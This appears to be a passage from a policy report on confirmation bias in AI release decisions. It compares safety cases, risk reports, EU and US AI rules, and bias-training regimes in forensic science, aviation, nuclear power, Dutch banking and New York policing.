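Barrett and colleagues recommend a "dialectical method" for safety cases. Challengers from inside and outside the company have the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developer's argument. Each flaw they find is a defeater, which the developer has to resolve by changing either the system or the argument. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked in much the same way.

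The challengers act much like devil's advocates, but they put their objections in writing and someone must answer them. They also have time to look for evidence, whereas a committee member in a meeting can usually only raise a doubt. So the disappointing results for devil's advocates may not apply to them. No trial seems to have compared safety cases written with and without such challengers.

Barrett and colleagues' seven-component fragment shows why even one missed flaw matters. To be 95% sure of the whole, one has to be 99.3% sure of each component (the seventh root of 0.95). They got the same answer by adding the doubts, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. This method works even if the components aren't independent, because the chance that at least one fails is never greater than the sum of their separate chances of failing.

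If a challenger then shows that one component has a 10% chance of being false instead of 0.7%, confidence in the whole fragment falls from 95% to 0.993⁶ × 0.9, or about 86%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can be 99.3% sure of a component that depends on predicting future events, and a complete safety case would have many more than seven components.

The target may be easier to reach if several different arguments support a claim. Two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to be sound give 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% confidence that at least one is. However, writers who share a blind spot may make the same mistake in both, and then the second argument adds much less. It would therefore be useful for a challenger to look for mistakes the arguments share.

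Developers can't investigate every defeater at once. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking them by how much they would lower confidence, how badly they would damage the logic, how likely they are to be right, and how much work they would take to resolve. Bias could return at this point, since a developer that does its own ranking may judge the most awkward defeaters unlikely or too much work to resolve.

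Barrett and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the probabilities. They adapt the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see what the others said, and revise. Language models play the experts, so outsiders can repeat the process and read the reasoning. This would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient number without anyone noticing. But an estimate that others can reproduce may still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may make the same errors.

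### Does writing a safety case bias the writers?

Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases may encourage the bias that challengers are supposed to correct. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, he argues that researchers who have to explain why a model is safe will start to think like advocates. He expects the effect to be worse because a company probably wouldn't stop if it couldn't make a good case, and would want the case to make the company look as good as possible.

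Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. A risk report collects the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It doesn't have to reach a verdict. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company would review the report, check the company's redactions and comment on the level of risk.

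Greenblatt considers the objection that this lets developers off too lightly. Companies can hide unwelcome evidence or avoid looking for it. A lack of evidence counts against a release if they have to prove safety, but in favour of it if critics have to prove danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but he doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to stop a company. He also thinks that asking for safety cases makes employees less likely to look for signs of danger. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others could criticise it.

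One reader commenting at Redwood Research doubted that the document's name would make much difference, since a company that doesn't want to discuss extreme dangers can leave them out of either kind of document. Greenblatt concedes that writers of risk reports may also feel pressure to play down their concerns.

Safety engineers had a similar argument after a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, looks back on it in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017). Contractors preparing the Nimrod's safety case in 2004 and 2005 had produced a great deal of paper saying that the aircraft was safe, but had missed obvious risks. He calls this "paper safety" and writes that its causes included the assumption that the aircraft was already safe and audits that checked only whether people had followed the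 process. His review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", for much the same reason that Greenblatt prefers risk reports.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply on behalf of safety engineering. They accept that safety cases can become paper safety, which they see as the concern behind Greenblatt's criticism, but they blame the way people write safety cases for AI. In established industries, engineers start the case when development starts, base it on a systematic search for hazards, and update it until the system is retired. Writers of AI safety cases have mostly waited until the end of development and then argued that tests found nothing dangerous. The paper points out that nobody considers an aircraft safe merely because it didn't crash during tests. It also reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

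Starting a safety case early could plausibly reduce bias, because a team that lists the hazards before it has a product has less to defend. An industry with long experience of safety cases still produced a very bad one for the Nimrod aircraft. But that one was written after the aircraft had been flying for decades, so it doesn't settle whether starting early helps.

A written argument can also expose weak reasoning, whatever effect it has on the writers. The cyber safety case that Barrett and colleagues worked from includes the claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues noticed that evidence was attached directly to this claim, with no argument for why it supports the claim. They could see the gap because the steps of the case are set out in a diagram. A reader might easily miss the same gap in a long report that discusses evidence on both sides without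 stating a definite claim.

Greenblatt's concern could be valid and this benefit still real, because the concern is about what writers fail to look for and the benefit depends on what readers can check. An experiment could test his claim by giving several teams the same mixed evidence about a model, asking half to write a safety case and half to write a risk report, and counting how many known dangers each team found. Neither side cites such an experiment.

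### Whether procedures work better than training

No trial has directly compared a procedure with training for confirmation bias in risk decisions. The trial of Heuer's method can't separate their effects, because the same analysts received both the course and the procedure. Comparing results across studies is also misleading, because the studies measured different things. The racing case measured a decision that students didn't know was a test, while Lord and colleagues measured ratings and choices of questions right after giving an instruction.

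The evidence suggests that some procedures are more likely to work than others. Hiding a suspect's story from a DNA analyst works even if she makes no effort to be fair, and an outside challenger has no stake in the launch. Heuer's method leaves the decision with the same person and gives her more steps, which she can do badly. A question about the opposite result also relies on the same person, but it's short enough that she may actually answer it. These are reasons to expect a difference, but only a direct comparison could show how large it is.

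Training and procedures also fail in different ways. People forget their training, or they leave and their successors haven't had it. A procedure stays in force when staff change, but people can come to follow it without thinking. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that safety cases for offshore installations are now 400 to 800 pages long, and that very few of the workers they should protect will ever read one. Procedures can also change unintentionally. According to Dhami and colleagues, a British defence intelligence manual describes a version of Heuer's method in which analysts add up scores for how well the evidence fits each hypothesis. Analysts who follow the manual believe they are using Heuer's method, but his rule is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis.

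A manager can check whether the effects of training have faded by testing staff again after six months. It's harder to tell whether reviews have become an empty ritual, because a careless reviewer and a careful one can hand in the same completed form. Counting how often a challenge led to a new test, a changed estimate or a delayed release would be more informative. If forty reviews in a row changed nothing, it's more likely that the challengers had stopped looking hard or that nobody was listening to them than that all the developer's safety cases were excellent.

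Combining training with changes to the procedure might help, since people who understand why a procedure exists may be less likely to treat it as paperwork. Fasolo and colleagues found six experiments that combined the two, and the results were mixed. In one, with 9,532 people choosing health insurance, training did not have the desired effect when researchers combined it with a better ordering of the plans. The half-day course on Heuer's method didn't get most analysts to follow the method's central rule, even though they used the method soon afterwards and knew that researchers would read their work.

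## What AI laws and standards now ask for

The European Union and several American states now regulate AI developers, but none of the binding rules in the table names confirmation bias or requires training against it for the people who decide whether to release a model. Some of the rules mention training, and one names automation bias, a different cognitive bias, but that rule concerns people who oversee a finished system.

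| Instrument | Whom it covers | Training | Cognitive bias named | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Measures to support "AI literacy" | None | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | None | Automation bias | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers must have the necessary training | None | The same |
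| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | No set course | None | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | None | None | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | None | None | A state office and the attorney general |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Anyone, voluntarily | Training in AI risk management | Human cognitive bias in general | Nobody |
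| NIST SP 1270 | Anyone, voluntarily | None | Many, including confirmation bias | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Whatever staff need to be competent | None in its rules on competence | Certification bodies, if the organisation wants a certificate |

EU law defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer as an organisation that uses one.

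### AI literacy in the European Union

Article 4 has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, explains that it first required providers and deployers to "ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this requirement on 27 July 2026. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators explained that strict duties did not suit every company and were a burden on small ones. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the result an obligation of means, which requires a company to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result.

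A course on confirmation bias could probably count as such a measure. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks, according to the copy in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. Teaching evaluators to recognise a weak test fits that definition. But an hour of training on how chatbots work also fits, and a company that offered only that might comply just as well.

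Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) summarises the Commission's view that people with deep technical knowledge, such as engineers, may still need training, and that their employer should consider whether they understand the risks and how to avoid them. It's less clear that Article 4 covers a release committee. The article refers to staff and other people "dealing with the operation and use of AI systems", and deciding whether to put a system on sale is not obviously operation or use.

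Compliance is also difficult to check. Burges Salmon's *AI literacy* reports that, before the Omnibus, the Commission's view was that employers had no duty to measure what their employees know. The new wording gives employers even less reason to measure it, so an inspector may see little more than a list of courses and attendees. Quiz scores would not necessarily help, because people who watched the training video scored higher than those who played the detective game but later showed more bias.

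Cabral (2025) pointed out that the Act's list of fines left out Article 4, so a company could break that rule without being fined under the Act. The Omnibus appears to have changed this for the largest developers. It put the European Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. For these systems, the AI Office can impose fines for breaking any applicable provision, including those missing from the old list. On a plain reading, that includes Article 4. A developer might now be fined for doing nothing about AI literacy, but would not be if it had made any reasonable effort.

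The AI Office's powers of investigation may matter more than its fines. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its records and ask staff to explain facts or documents. They could learn much more about how staff judged a test result by talking to them for an hour than by reading a training register. But they can use these powers only to investigate possible breaches of the Act, and no article prohibits reading evidence one-sidedly.

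Many AI risk decisions also fall outside most of the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking test need not stop. The test was internal, so this exclusion would probably have covered a similar decision in Europe. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess risks, which start earlier.

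### Automation bias among overseers

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of lifts. Article 14 requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets their overseers "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the output. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text in force since the Omnibus, which did not change this duty.

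Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They list confirmation bias among those it leaves out, and found no explanation in the legislative history for why it mentions only automation bias. The European Parliament had cited experiments on automation bias and called for human oversight based on appropriate training, but the final recitals, which explain the law's purpose, no longer refer to the bias.

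Article 14 names only automation bias, but even users of a system can be biased in other ways. Suppose a benefits official follows the software's advice to investigate a claimant only when the advice fits her opinion of the claimant's neighbourhood. She may overrule half of the recommendations, so she wouldn't seem to rely on the software too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this behaviour, called selective adherence, in the Netherlands. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, which might cover her case, but a provider that warned her only about automation bias would not have addressed her mistake.

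The provider has the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls much of what causes it. Laux and Ruschemeier mention workload, the working environment and whether people have to account for their decisions. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as just a notification requirement. Judging by the training trials, notification alone would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias, and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

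Enforcing an awareness duty is hard because an authority rarely knows what an unbiased overseer would have decided. If software is right in 95 cases out of 100, an overseer who accepts every recommendation makes five mistakes. An overseer who catches all five errors but overrules five correct recommendations also makes five. The first may have automation bias and the second may distrust the software too much, but an authority can tell them apart only if it knows which recommendations were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias could push overseers towards excessive distrust.

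Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). This is firmer than Article 4's requirement because it bars people without the necessary training from the role. But it doesn't specify what the training should contain, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

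One provision changes the procedure instead of relying on awareness of bias. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1% of false matches. If the second person knows the first one's verdict and goes along with half of the wrong ones, both will confirm 5%. The checks need to be separate because other information can sway a judgement, as it did when the fingerprint examiners changed their minds after hearing a story about the case. Police and border authorities can be exempt from the rule where the law considers it disproportionate.

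None of these rules for high-risk systems applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until someone changes their design significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

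### Risk culture in the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies more directly to the people who decide whether to release a model. Its chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, is for developers of models that could pose "systemic" risks, such as helping people to build biological weapons. Signing the code is voluntary, but these developers must by law assess and reduce such risks, and following the code is one way to show that they do.

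The chapter asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, so that the people responsible for managing risks take a balanced approach to them. Its suggested signs of such a culture include letting staff challenge decisions, and giving risk assessors enough independence and suitable incentives to assess risks without bias. Of the rules covered here, this one comes closest to addressing confirmation bias among a developer's own staff. It targets motivated reasoning in particular, because incentives and independence affect what people want to find. It would do less for evaluators whose bias has no motive, and the code doesn't prescribe a training course for them.

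Some of the chapter's other requirements resemble procedures that reduced bias in experiments. When a developer releases a model, it has to report to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how it made the decision. Asking for those conditions is a little like asking people to consider the opposite result. But people who write down the conditions after deciding may look for ones that seem remote, and the experimenters asked people to consider the opposite before they had reached a verdict.

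The code also expects developers to use qualified outside evaluators. Exceptions include cases where the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or where the developer searches for suitable evaluators and finds none. How much outside evaluators can help depends on their access, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires transparency and lets developers choose how they make release decisions. Large developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks. It must cover how they use outside assessors and how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

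METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the SB 53 clause that requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the framework included a course on confirmation bias for the developer's release committee and the company then failed to hold it, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 can thus make a voluntary promise of bias training enforceable, which also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to leave it out.

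SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. People with confirmation bias believe what they write, so they act in good faith, and a prosecutor would have to show that their belief was unreasonable. That might be possible if a team had treated a very weak test as proof of safety, but it would be difficult if the team had only examined the bad results more critically than the good ones.

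New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's approach. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. But an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own framework will approve a review in which everyone filled in the right forms and misread the evidence. Audits of that kind were among the causes of the Nimrod's "paper safety". To find out whether the developer's staff tend to read test results too favourably, an auditor could take ten results and judge independently what each one shows.

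Two Californian bills address who checks AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection in court. AB 1405 would require people who audit AI systems to enrol with the state, and set standards for their conduct. Both approaches depend on auditors being independent, rather than on making a developer's staff less biased. Independence is harder if auditors compete for developers' business, because an auditor who hopes to keep a client also has a directional goal.

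### Voluntary standards

The most detailed treatment of human bias is in voluntary guidance. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US government's standards agency, NIST, distinguishes bias in institutions, bias in data and calculations, and human cognitive bias. According to the framework, cognitive bias can be expected in decisions throughout the life of an AI system, so it concerns developers as much as users. Separately, the framework recommends that organisations train staff in AI risk management, encourage critical thinking and involve assessors who did not build the system. But it doesn't recommend training against cognitive bias.

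An earlier NIST document, Special Publication 1270 (2022), includes a long glossary of biases and defines confirmation bias much as psychologists do. It mainly covers how biases of all kinds lead to AI systems that treat people unfairly. A developer could use it to explain why a team chose unrepresentative data, but it has little on how a committee should interpret the results of a test for dangerous capabilities.

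ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not mention any specific bias in its rules on competence. It requires an organisation to decide what competence its people need and make sure they have it through education, training or experience. If the organisation acts to fill a gap, such as by running a course, it must also evaluate whether the action worked, which Article 4 of the EU's Act does not require. A company that listed "weighing evidence fairly" as a necessary skill would therefore need some evidence that its course had improved that skill, and an outside certification body could ask to see it. A company that left the skill off its list would not need this evidence.

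These standards could still have legal effects. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A developer that wrote NIST's advice on training into its framework would have to follow it.

### What developers promise in their own policies

Whether American law addresses confirmation bias thus depends largely on what developers write in their policies. METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and identified nine common elements. These do not include staff training or any measure against cognitive bias. An individual company could still promise such training, because the list covers only what several policies share, and all twelve policies provide for updates.

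The policies contain measures that might limit the effects of bias. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The EU's code and SB 53 also call for thresholds. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a committee to demand more proof of danger than of safety, because everyone can see what the threshold was before the results came in.

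Some companies word their risk thresholds in ways that leave room for interpretation. In the policy that METR examined, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's equivalent for biological and chemical weapons referred to "meaningful" assistance to novices. Two reviewers could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the help was significant, as two groups once watched the same videotape and disagreed about a child's ability. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its policy because they are flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. That is a fair reason, but flexibility also lets a reviewer's expectations influence the answer more.

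A numerical threshold leaves less room for interpretation, but bias can still affect how hard the team tries to get the model to reach it. In the earlier example, 80 out of 100 dangerous models would stay below the same threshold on the weak test, compared with 20 on the strong one. Developers can guard against this by committing to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. METR found that commitment in only seven of the twelve policies. Among the nine companies with capability thresholds, only Magic and xAI had not made it. Their policies were also among those that relied most on numerical benchmarks.

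## Bias training required in other fields and what checks on it found

The AI rules described above don't require the people who decide on releases to train against confirmation bias. Regulators in some other fields have long required training in judgement or supervised people's judgement directly. The table compares four such regimes with a New York City police course on implicit bias (automatic associations and stereotypes about social groups). Implicit bias differs from confirmation bias, but the course was very large, and researchers checked its effects using records of what officers did afterwards.

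| Field | What the organisation must do, or did | How others check |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic science, England and Wales | Employ competent staff and guard against cognitive bias | An accreditation body assesses laboratories, and examiners take proficiency tests |
| Airlines, United States and Europe | Train crews in communication and joint decisions | Instructors and examiners watch crews in simulators and on flights |
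| Nuclear power, United States | Derive training from an analysis of each job | An industry body accredits the training, and the regulator can inspect it |
| Banking, Netherlands | Appoint directors capable of balanced decisions | The central bank's psychologists watch boards at work |
| Police, New York City | Gave officers a one-day course on implicit bias | Researchers compared surveys with enforcement records |

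None of these cases provides good evidence that compulsory training makes decisions less biased, but several of the regimes test how people perform, which is much more informative than attendance records.

### Forensic science in England and Wales

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025) has legal force for laboratories, police units and individual experts who do certain kinds of forensic work for criminal cases, such as DNA analysis and fingerprint comparison. The current version took effect on 2 October 2025. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and most of what it says about bias training is a recommendation. Each forensic unit must decide what competence a role requires, and the code recommends that the unit consider including material on cognitive bias and how to mitigate it, where relevant.

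Units that compare fingerprints must have safeguards against cognitive bias, but they can choose which ones. The code gives two examples: blind examination or verification, and "training and awareness". A unit could therefore comply without a training course. The code's most direct requirement to consider confirmation bias applies to specialists from outside the forensic profession, who rarely give evidence in criminal cases. They must consider how the bias could affect each stage of their work and use suitable ways to avoid it.

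The code is stricter about procedures. If a finding depends on an examiner's experience rather than direct objective data, any second examiner who checks it must not know what the first one found. Units must record disagreements between examiners, and any rewards for staff must not depend on the outcome of a case. A similar rule on rewards at an AI developer would stop the company from tying an evaluator's bonus to a launch.

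UKAS, the national accreditation body, assesses forensic units against the code and international laboratory standards, and looks at each accredited activity at least once every four years. Accreditation did not carry over automatically when the code changed in 2025. Units that had complied with the first version could request an assessment for the second, according to UKAS's *Technical Bulletin* (2025). Units must also let UKAS pass relevant information to the regulator, who can investigate and issue compliance notices. Experts must declare in most of their formal reports whether they complied with the code. If they did not, they must explain how they reduced the risk, so a defence lawyer can see the failure and ask about it in court.

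The code also defines competence as something people show consistently in their work, and it requires fingerprint examiners to take tests that include prints whose true source is known. Units must look for suitable external proficiency tests and treat a poor result as they would faulty casework.

The Forensic Science Regulator's older guidance, *Cognitive Bias Effects Relevant to Forensic Science Examinations* (2020), recommends practical training in which examiners experience the bias themselves, so they realise that diligence won't prevent it. It calls blind trials, in which the examiner believes a test is a real case, effectively the gold standard. These are difficult to set up, and many laboratories use a mixture of announced and unannounced tests. The guidance isn't binding, and its 2020 update did not include a new review of the research, but the Regulator treats it as valid until a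 replacement appears.

Even an unannounced test mainly measures accuracy. An examiner who gets 5% of difficult comparisons wrong has a 36% chance of completing a test of 20 such comparisons without a mistake. If she makes one, testers can't tell from the result whether she was biased, tired or badly trained. To detect bias, they would have to show examiners the same prints with different background stories, as Dror and colleagues did in their fingerprint experiment.

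According to the guidance, the extent of bias in real forensic work "has yet to be fully evaluated". No published study seems to have compared biased findings before and after the code became law. UKAS can establish that a laboratory has and follows a procedure for blind checks, but that doesn't show how many wrong results the checks prevent, or whether bias training prevents any.

### Flight crews

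Crew resource management is training in how a flight crew communicates, divides work and makes decisions. One of the accidents that led to it happened on 28 December 1978, when a United Airlines crew spent about an hour near Portland, Oregon, dealing with a landing-gear problem and ran out of fuel. Ten people died. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but the captain did not respond in time.

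The captain was preoccupied, which is different from favouring a belief. But the training teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen, which could also help when a captain has settled on the wrong explanation. This makes it more like the procedures for encouraging dissent than the detective game, which trains people to reason better on their own.

Since 1998, US airlines have been allowed to use only pilots who have completed approved training in crew resource management. The Federal Aviation Administration warns in its guidance that a single course isn't enough and recommends regular practice with feedback. In a typical exercise, a crew flies a complete trip in a simulator, faces a problem during the flight, and then reviews what happened with an instructor.

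European researchers developed a rating system called NOTECHS to help examiners judge these skills. It covers cooperation, leadership, situational awareness and decision-making. To rate decision-making, examiners consider, among other things, whether the pilots came up with more than one option and reviewed the result of their choice. Examiners rate what they can see and hear, so they don't have to guess how open-minded the pilots are. A safety manager could similarly rate a release committee by noting whether anyone proposed a second explanation for a test result.

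Some airlines also carry out "line operations safety audits", in which trained observers sit in the cockpit during normal flights and record errors and how the crew deals with them. The airline agrees not to use the records to punish or fail any pilot, so crews have less reason to behave unusually well, and the observers can see how they work when nobody is grading them.

The evidence that training has an effect is better in aviation than in the other three regimes. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 evaluations of crew resource management training. Participants generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the studies couldn't show whether flying had become safer. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor et al., 2008) pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect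 on knowledge.

Accidents are too rare to show whether the training prevents them. Suppose a group of airlines would average five serious accidents in ten years without the training, and has three in the ten years after the training begins. That result is only about 1.5 times as likely if the training halved the accident rate as if it did nothing, so it is weak evidence that the training works. Aircraft, weather forecasts and air traffic control would also have improved in the meantime. A regulator that judged AI developers' training by the number of serious incidents would have the same difficulty.

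Robert Helmreich, Ashleigh Merritt and John Wilhelm made a similar point about accident rates in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999). They also reported that a small number of pilots rejected the training's message, and that some of them came out with worse attitudes than before. Among other pilots, support for the training's ideas tended to weaken over the years, even with refresher courses. An average improvement can therefore hide a few people whom the training didn't help, and these may include captains.

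### Nuclear power plants

Operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the accident there worse by misreading the evidence. In March 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. One instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. A light on the control panel seemed to confirm that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. Investigators criticised the operators' training, which had not prepared them for this combination of signs.

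Congress told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1982 to set standards for training. The commission at first relied on a voluntary industry scheme, which a court found insufficient in 1990. Its training rule, known as 10 CFR 50.120, followed in 1993. The rule doesn't mention confirmation bias or prescribe a syllabus. It requires plants to develop training for nine groups of staff, including shift supervisors and maintenance workers, in five steps:

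- Analyse the job.
- Derive learning objectives that describe what people should be able to do after training.
- Design and run the training around those objectives.
- Test whether trainees have mastered them.
- Evaluate and revise the training according to how trained people perform in the job.

For an AI evaluator, the analysis might identify "deciding how much a clean test result should lower the estimate of danger" as part of the job. The learning objective would be to do this correctly for tests of different strength. Trainees would have to work through results like those of the weak and strong tests described earlier, and recognise that they had learned very little from the weak one. Trainers would later check whether evaluators made the same distinction in their real reports. A general course on cognitive biases could easily miss this skill, because nobody would have asked which judgements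 the evaluator makes.

Instructors test the trainees, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (an industry body) reviews the programmes, and an associated board decides whether to accredit them. The commission accepts accreditation as a sign that a programme meets the rule, but can still inspect the programme. Reactor operators also need a licence. To keep it, they take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

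The rule's effect is hard to determine. It largely turned existing industry practice into law, so comparing plants before and after 1993 would reveal little. Plants also changed their equipment and emergency procedures after Three Mile Island. No study appears to have compared staff trained under the rule with similar staff trained differently.

The rule also leaves out the senior executives who weigh safety against the cost of stopping. In late 2001, the commission wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year to inspect for cracks, but the plant's owner persuaded it to accept a date in mid-February. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid in one place, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. Whatever the company's reasons for seeking more time, better training for control-room operators would not have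 changed its decision. Similarly, an AI rule that covered only evaluators would leave out the release committee.

### Bank boards in the Netherlands

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began supervising behaviour and culture at financial institutions, including among senior leaders, after the 2008 financial crisis, and employs psychologists to do so. Directors don't have to take a course on bias, but under a 2012 policy rule on their suitability for office, they are expected to be capable of balanced and consistent decision-making.

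The central bank describes its method in *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015). Supervisors read the documents behind important decisions, interview the people involved, and may send questionnaires or sit in on a board meeting. They look for patterns such as a dominant chief executive or directors who don't challenge one another. Then they discuss their findings with the board and may press it to change.

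Of the four regimes, this one examines the setting most like a release committee. An observer could see whether anyone asked for evidence against the favoured option and whether the chair took an objection seriously, whereas the minutes might record only that the board "discussed the risks". But directors know the supervisor is in the room, so they may invite more criticism than usual. They may also have settled the matter privately beforehand, in which case the observer would see a good discussion that did not affect the decision.

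Observers can be biased too. A psychologist who has heard that a chief executive is domineering may notice every interruption and miss the times he gives way. A second observer who knew nothing about the bank's reputation and rated the meeting separately would provide a partial check.

The central bank's published examples describe what supervisors noticed and how boards responded, but not whether the boards' decisions improved as a result. Testing that would require a comparison with similar banks that supervisors had not observed, and no such study seems to exist. A board's decisions are also hard to score, because luck also affects how a loan turns out.

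### Implicit bias training in the New York police

Implicit bias training spread through American police forces without much evidence that it changed what officers did. *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020) cites a CBS News survey in which 105 of 109 police departments said they provided such training, and it was compulsory in 93. New York began training its 36,000 officers in February 2018 with a commercial course called Fair and Impartial Policing, which explains the science of implicit bias and teaches five strategies for managing it.

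Officers answered a survey either before or after their training, alternating by day. The researchers compared the two groups, so having seen the questions before can't explain the results, though it may explain the national risk analysts' improvement. A second survey followed two to 13 months after the training.

| What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of implicit bias, on the day | A moderate improvement, though many officers' understanding remained limited |
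| Concern about discrimination and motivation to act without prejudice, on the day | A fairly small improvement |
| Officers' opinion of the course, on the day | 70% said that they understood implicit bias better |
| Use of the training in the past month, at the second survey | 42% had not tried to apply it, 31% had sometimes tried and 27% had tried frequently |
| Racial and ethnic disparities in stops, arrests, use of force and other actions | Not enough evidence to conclude that the training reduced them |

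Officers' intentions on the day of the training did not reliably predict what they did later. Nearly half had rated their likelihood of using all five strategies as 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Their understanding of the science had also faded somewhat by the second survey. Officers had some support from supervisors, as slightly more than half of the sergeants said they talked about implicit bias at start-of-shift meetings.

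To test whether the training affected enforcement, the police department trained groups of commands (local units such as precincts) in random order between May 2018 and April 2019. Groups still waiting for training served as a comparison for those already trained. This stepped-wedge design lets an organisation train everyone while still finding out whether the training works. *Implicit Bias Training for Police* (Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which covered 14,471 officers and used police records of individual events to measure outcomes.

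Worden and colleagues estimated how likely each kind of action was to involve a Black or Hispanic person compared with a White person, and found no statistically significant effect of training on any of these likelihoods. They also tested whether training worked differently for Black, Hispanic and White officers, or for officers who were more concerned about discrimination or more motivated to act without prejudice, and again found no significant effects.

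The training may still have had an effect too small for the trial to detect. Suppose that only the 27% of officers who often used the strategies changed their behaviour, and that they reduced a disparity in their own stops by a tenth. If they made a typical share of the stops, the disparity across the whole department would fall by less than 3%. Worden and colleagues compare the search for such an effect to looking for a needle in a haystack. The records also end in May 2019, about a month after the last officers took the course, so the trial can't show whether any benefits appeared later.

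Alternatively, the course may have addressed the wrong cause. According to the 2020 evaluation, nobody had shown that officers' implicit biases produce the disparities in enforcement. If the disparities mainly come from something else, such as where the department sends its patrols, even excellent training would leave them unchanged. AI developers could make the same mistake. If a company releases unsafe models because its tests are weak or its executives accept too much risk, training its evaluators against confirmation bias won't make the releases safer. The New York result also provides little evidence about whether training can reduce confirmation bias, since the course taught different skills for a different kind of decision.

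### What attendance figures leave out

Only the later survey and the enforcement records gave reason to doubt that New York's programme had succeeded. Attendance figures, a satisfaction survey and a knowledge test given on the day would all have made it look like a success.

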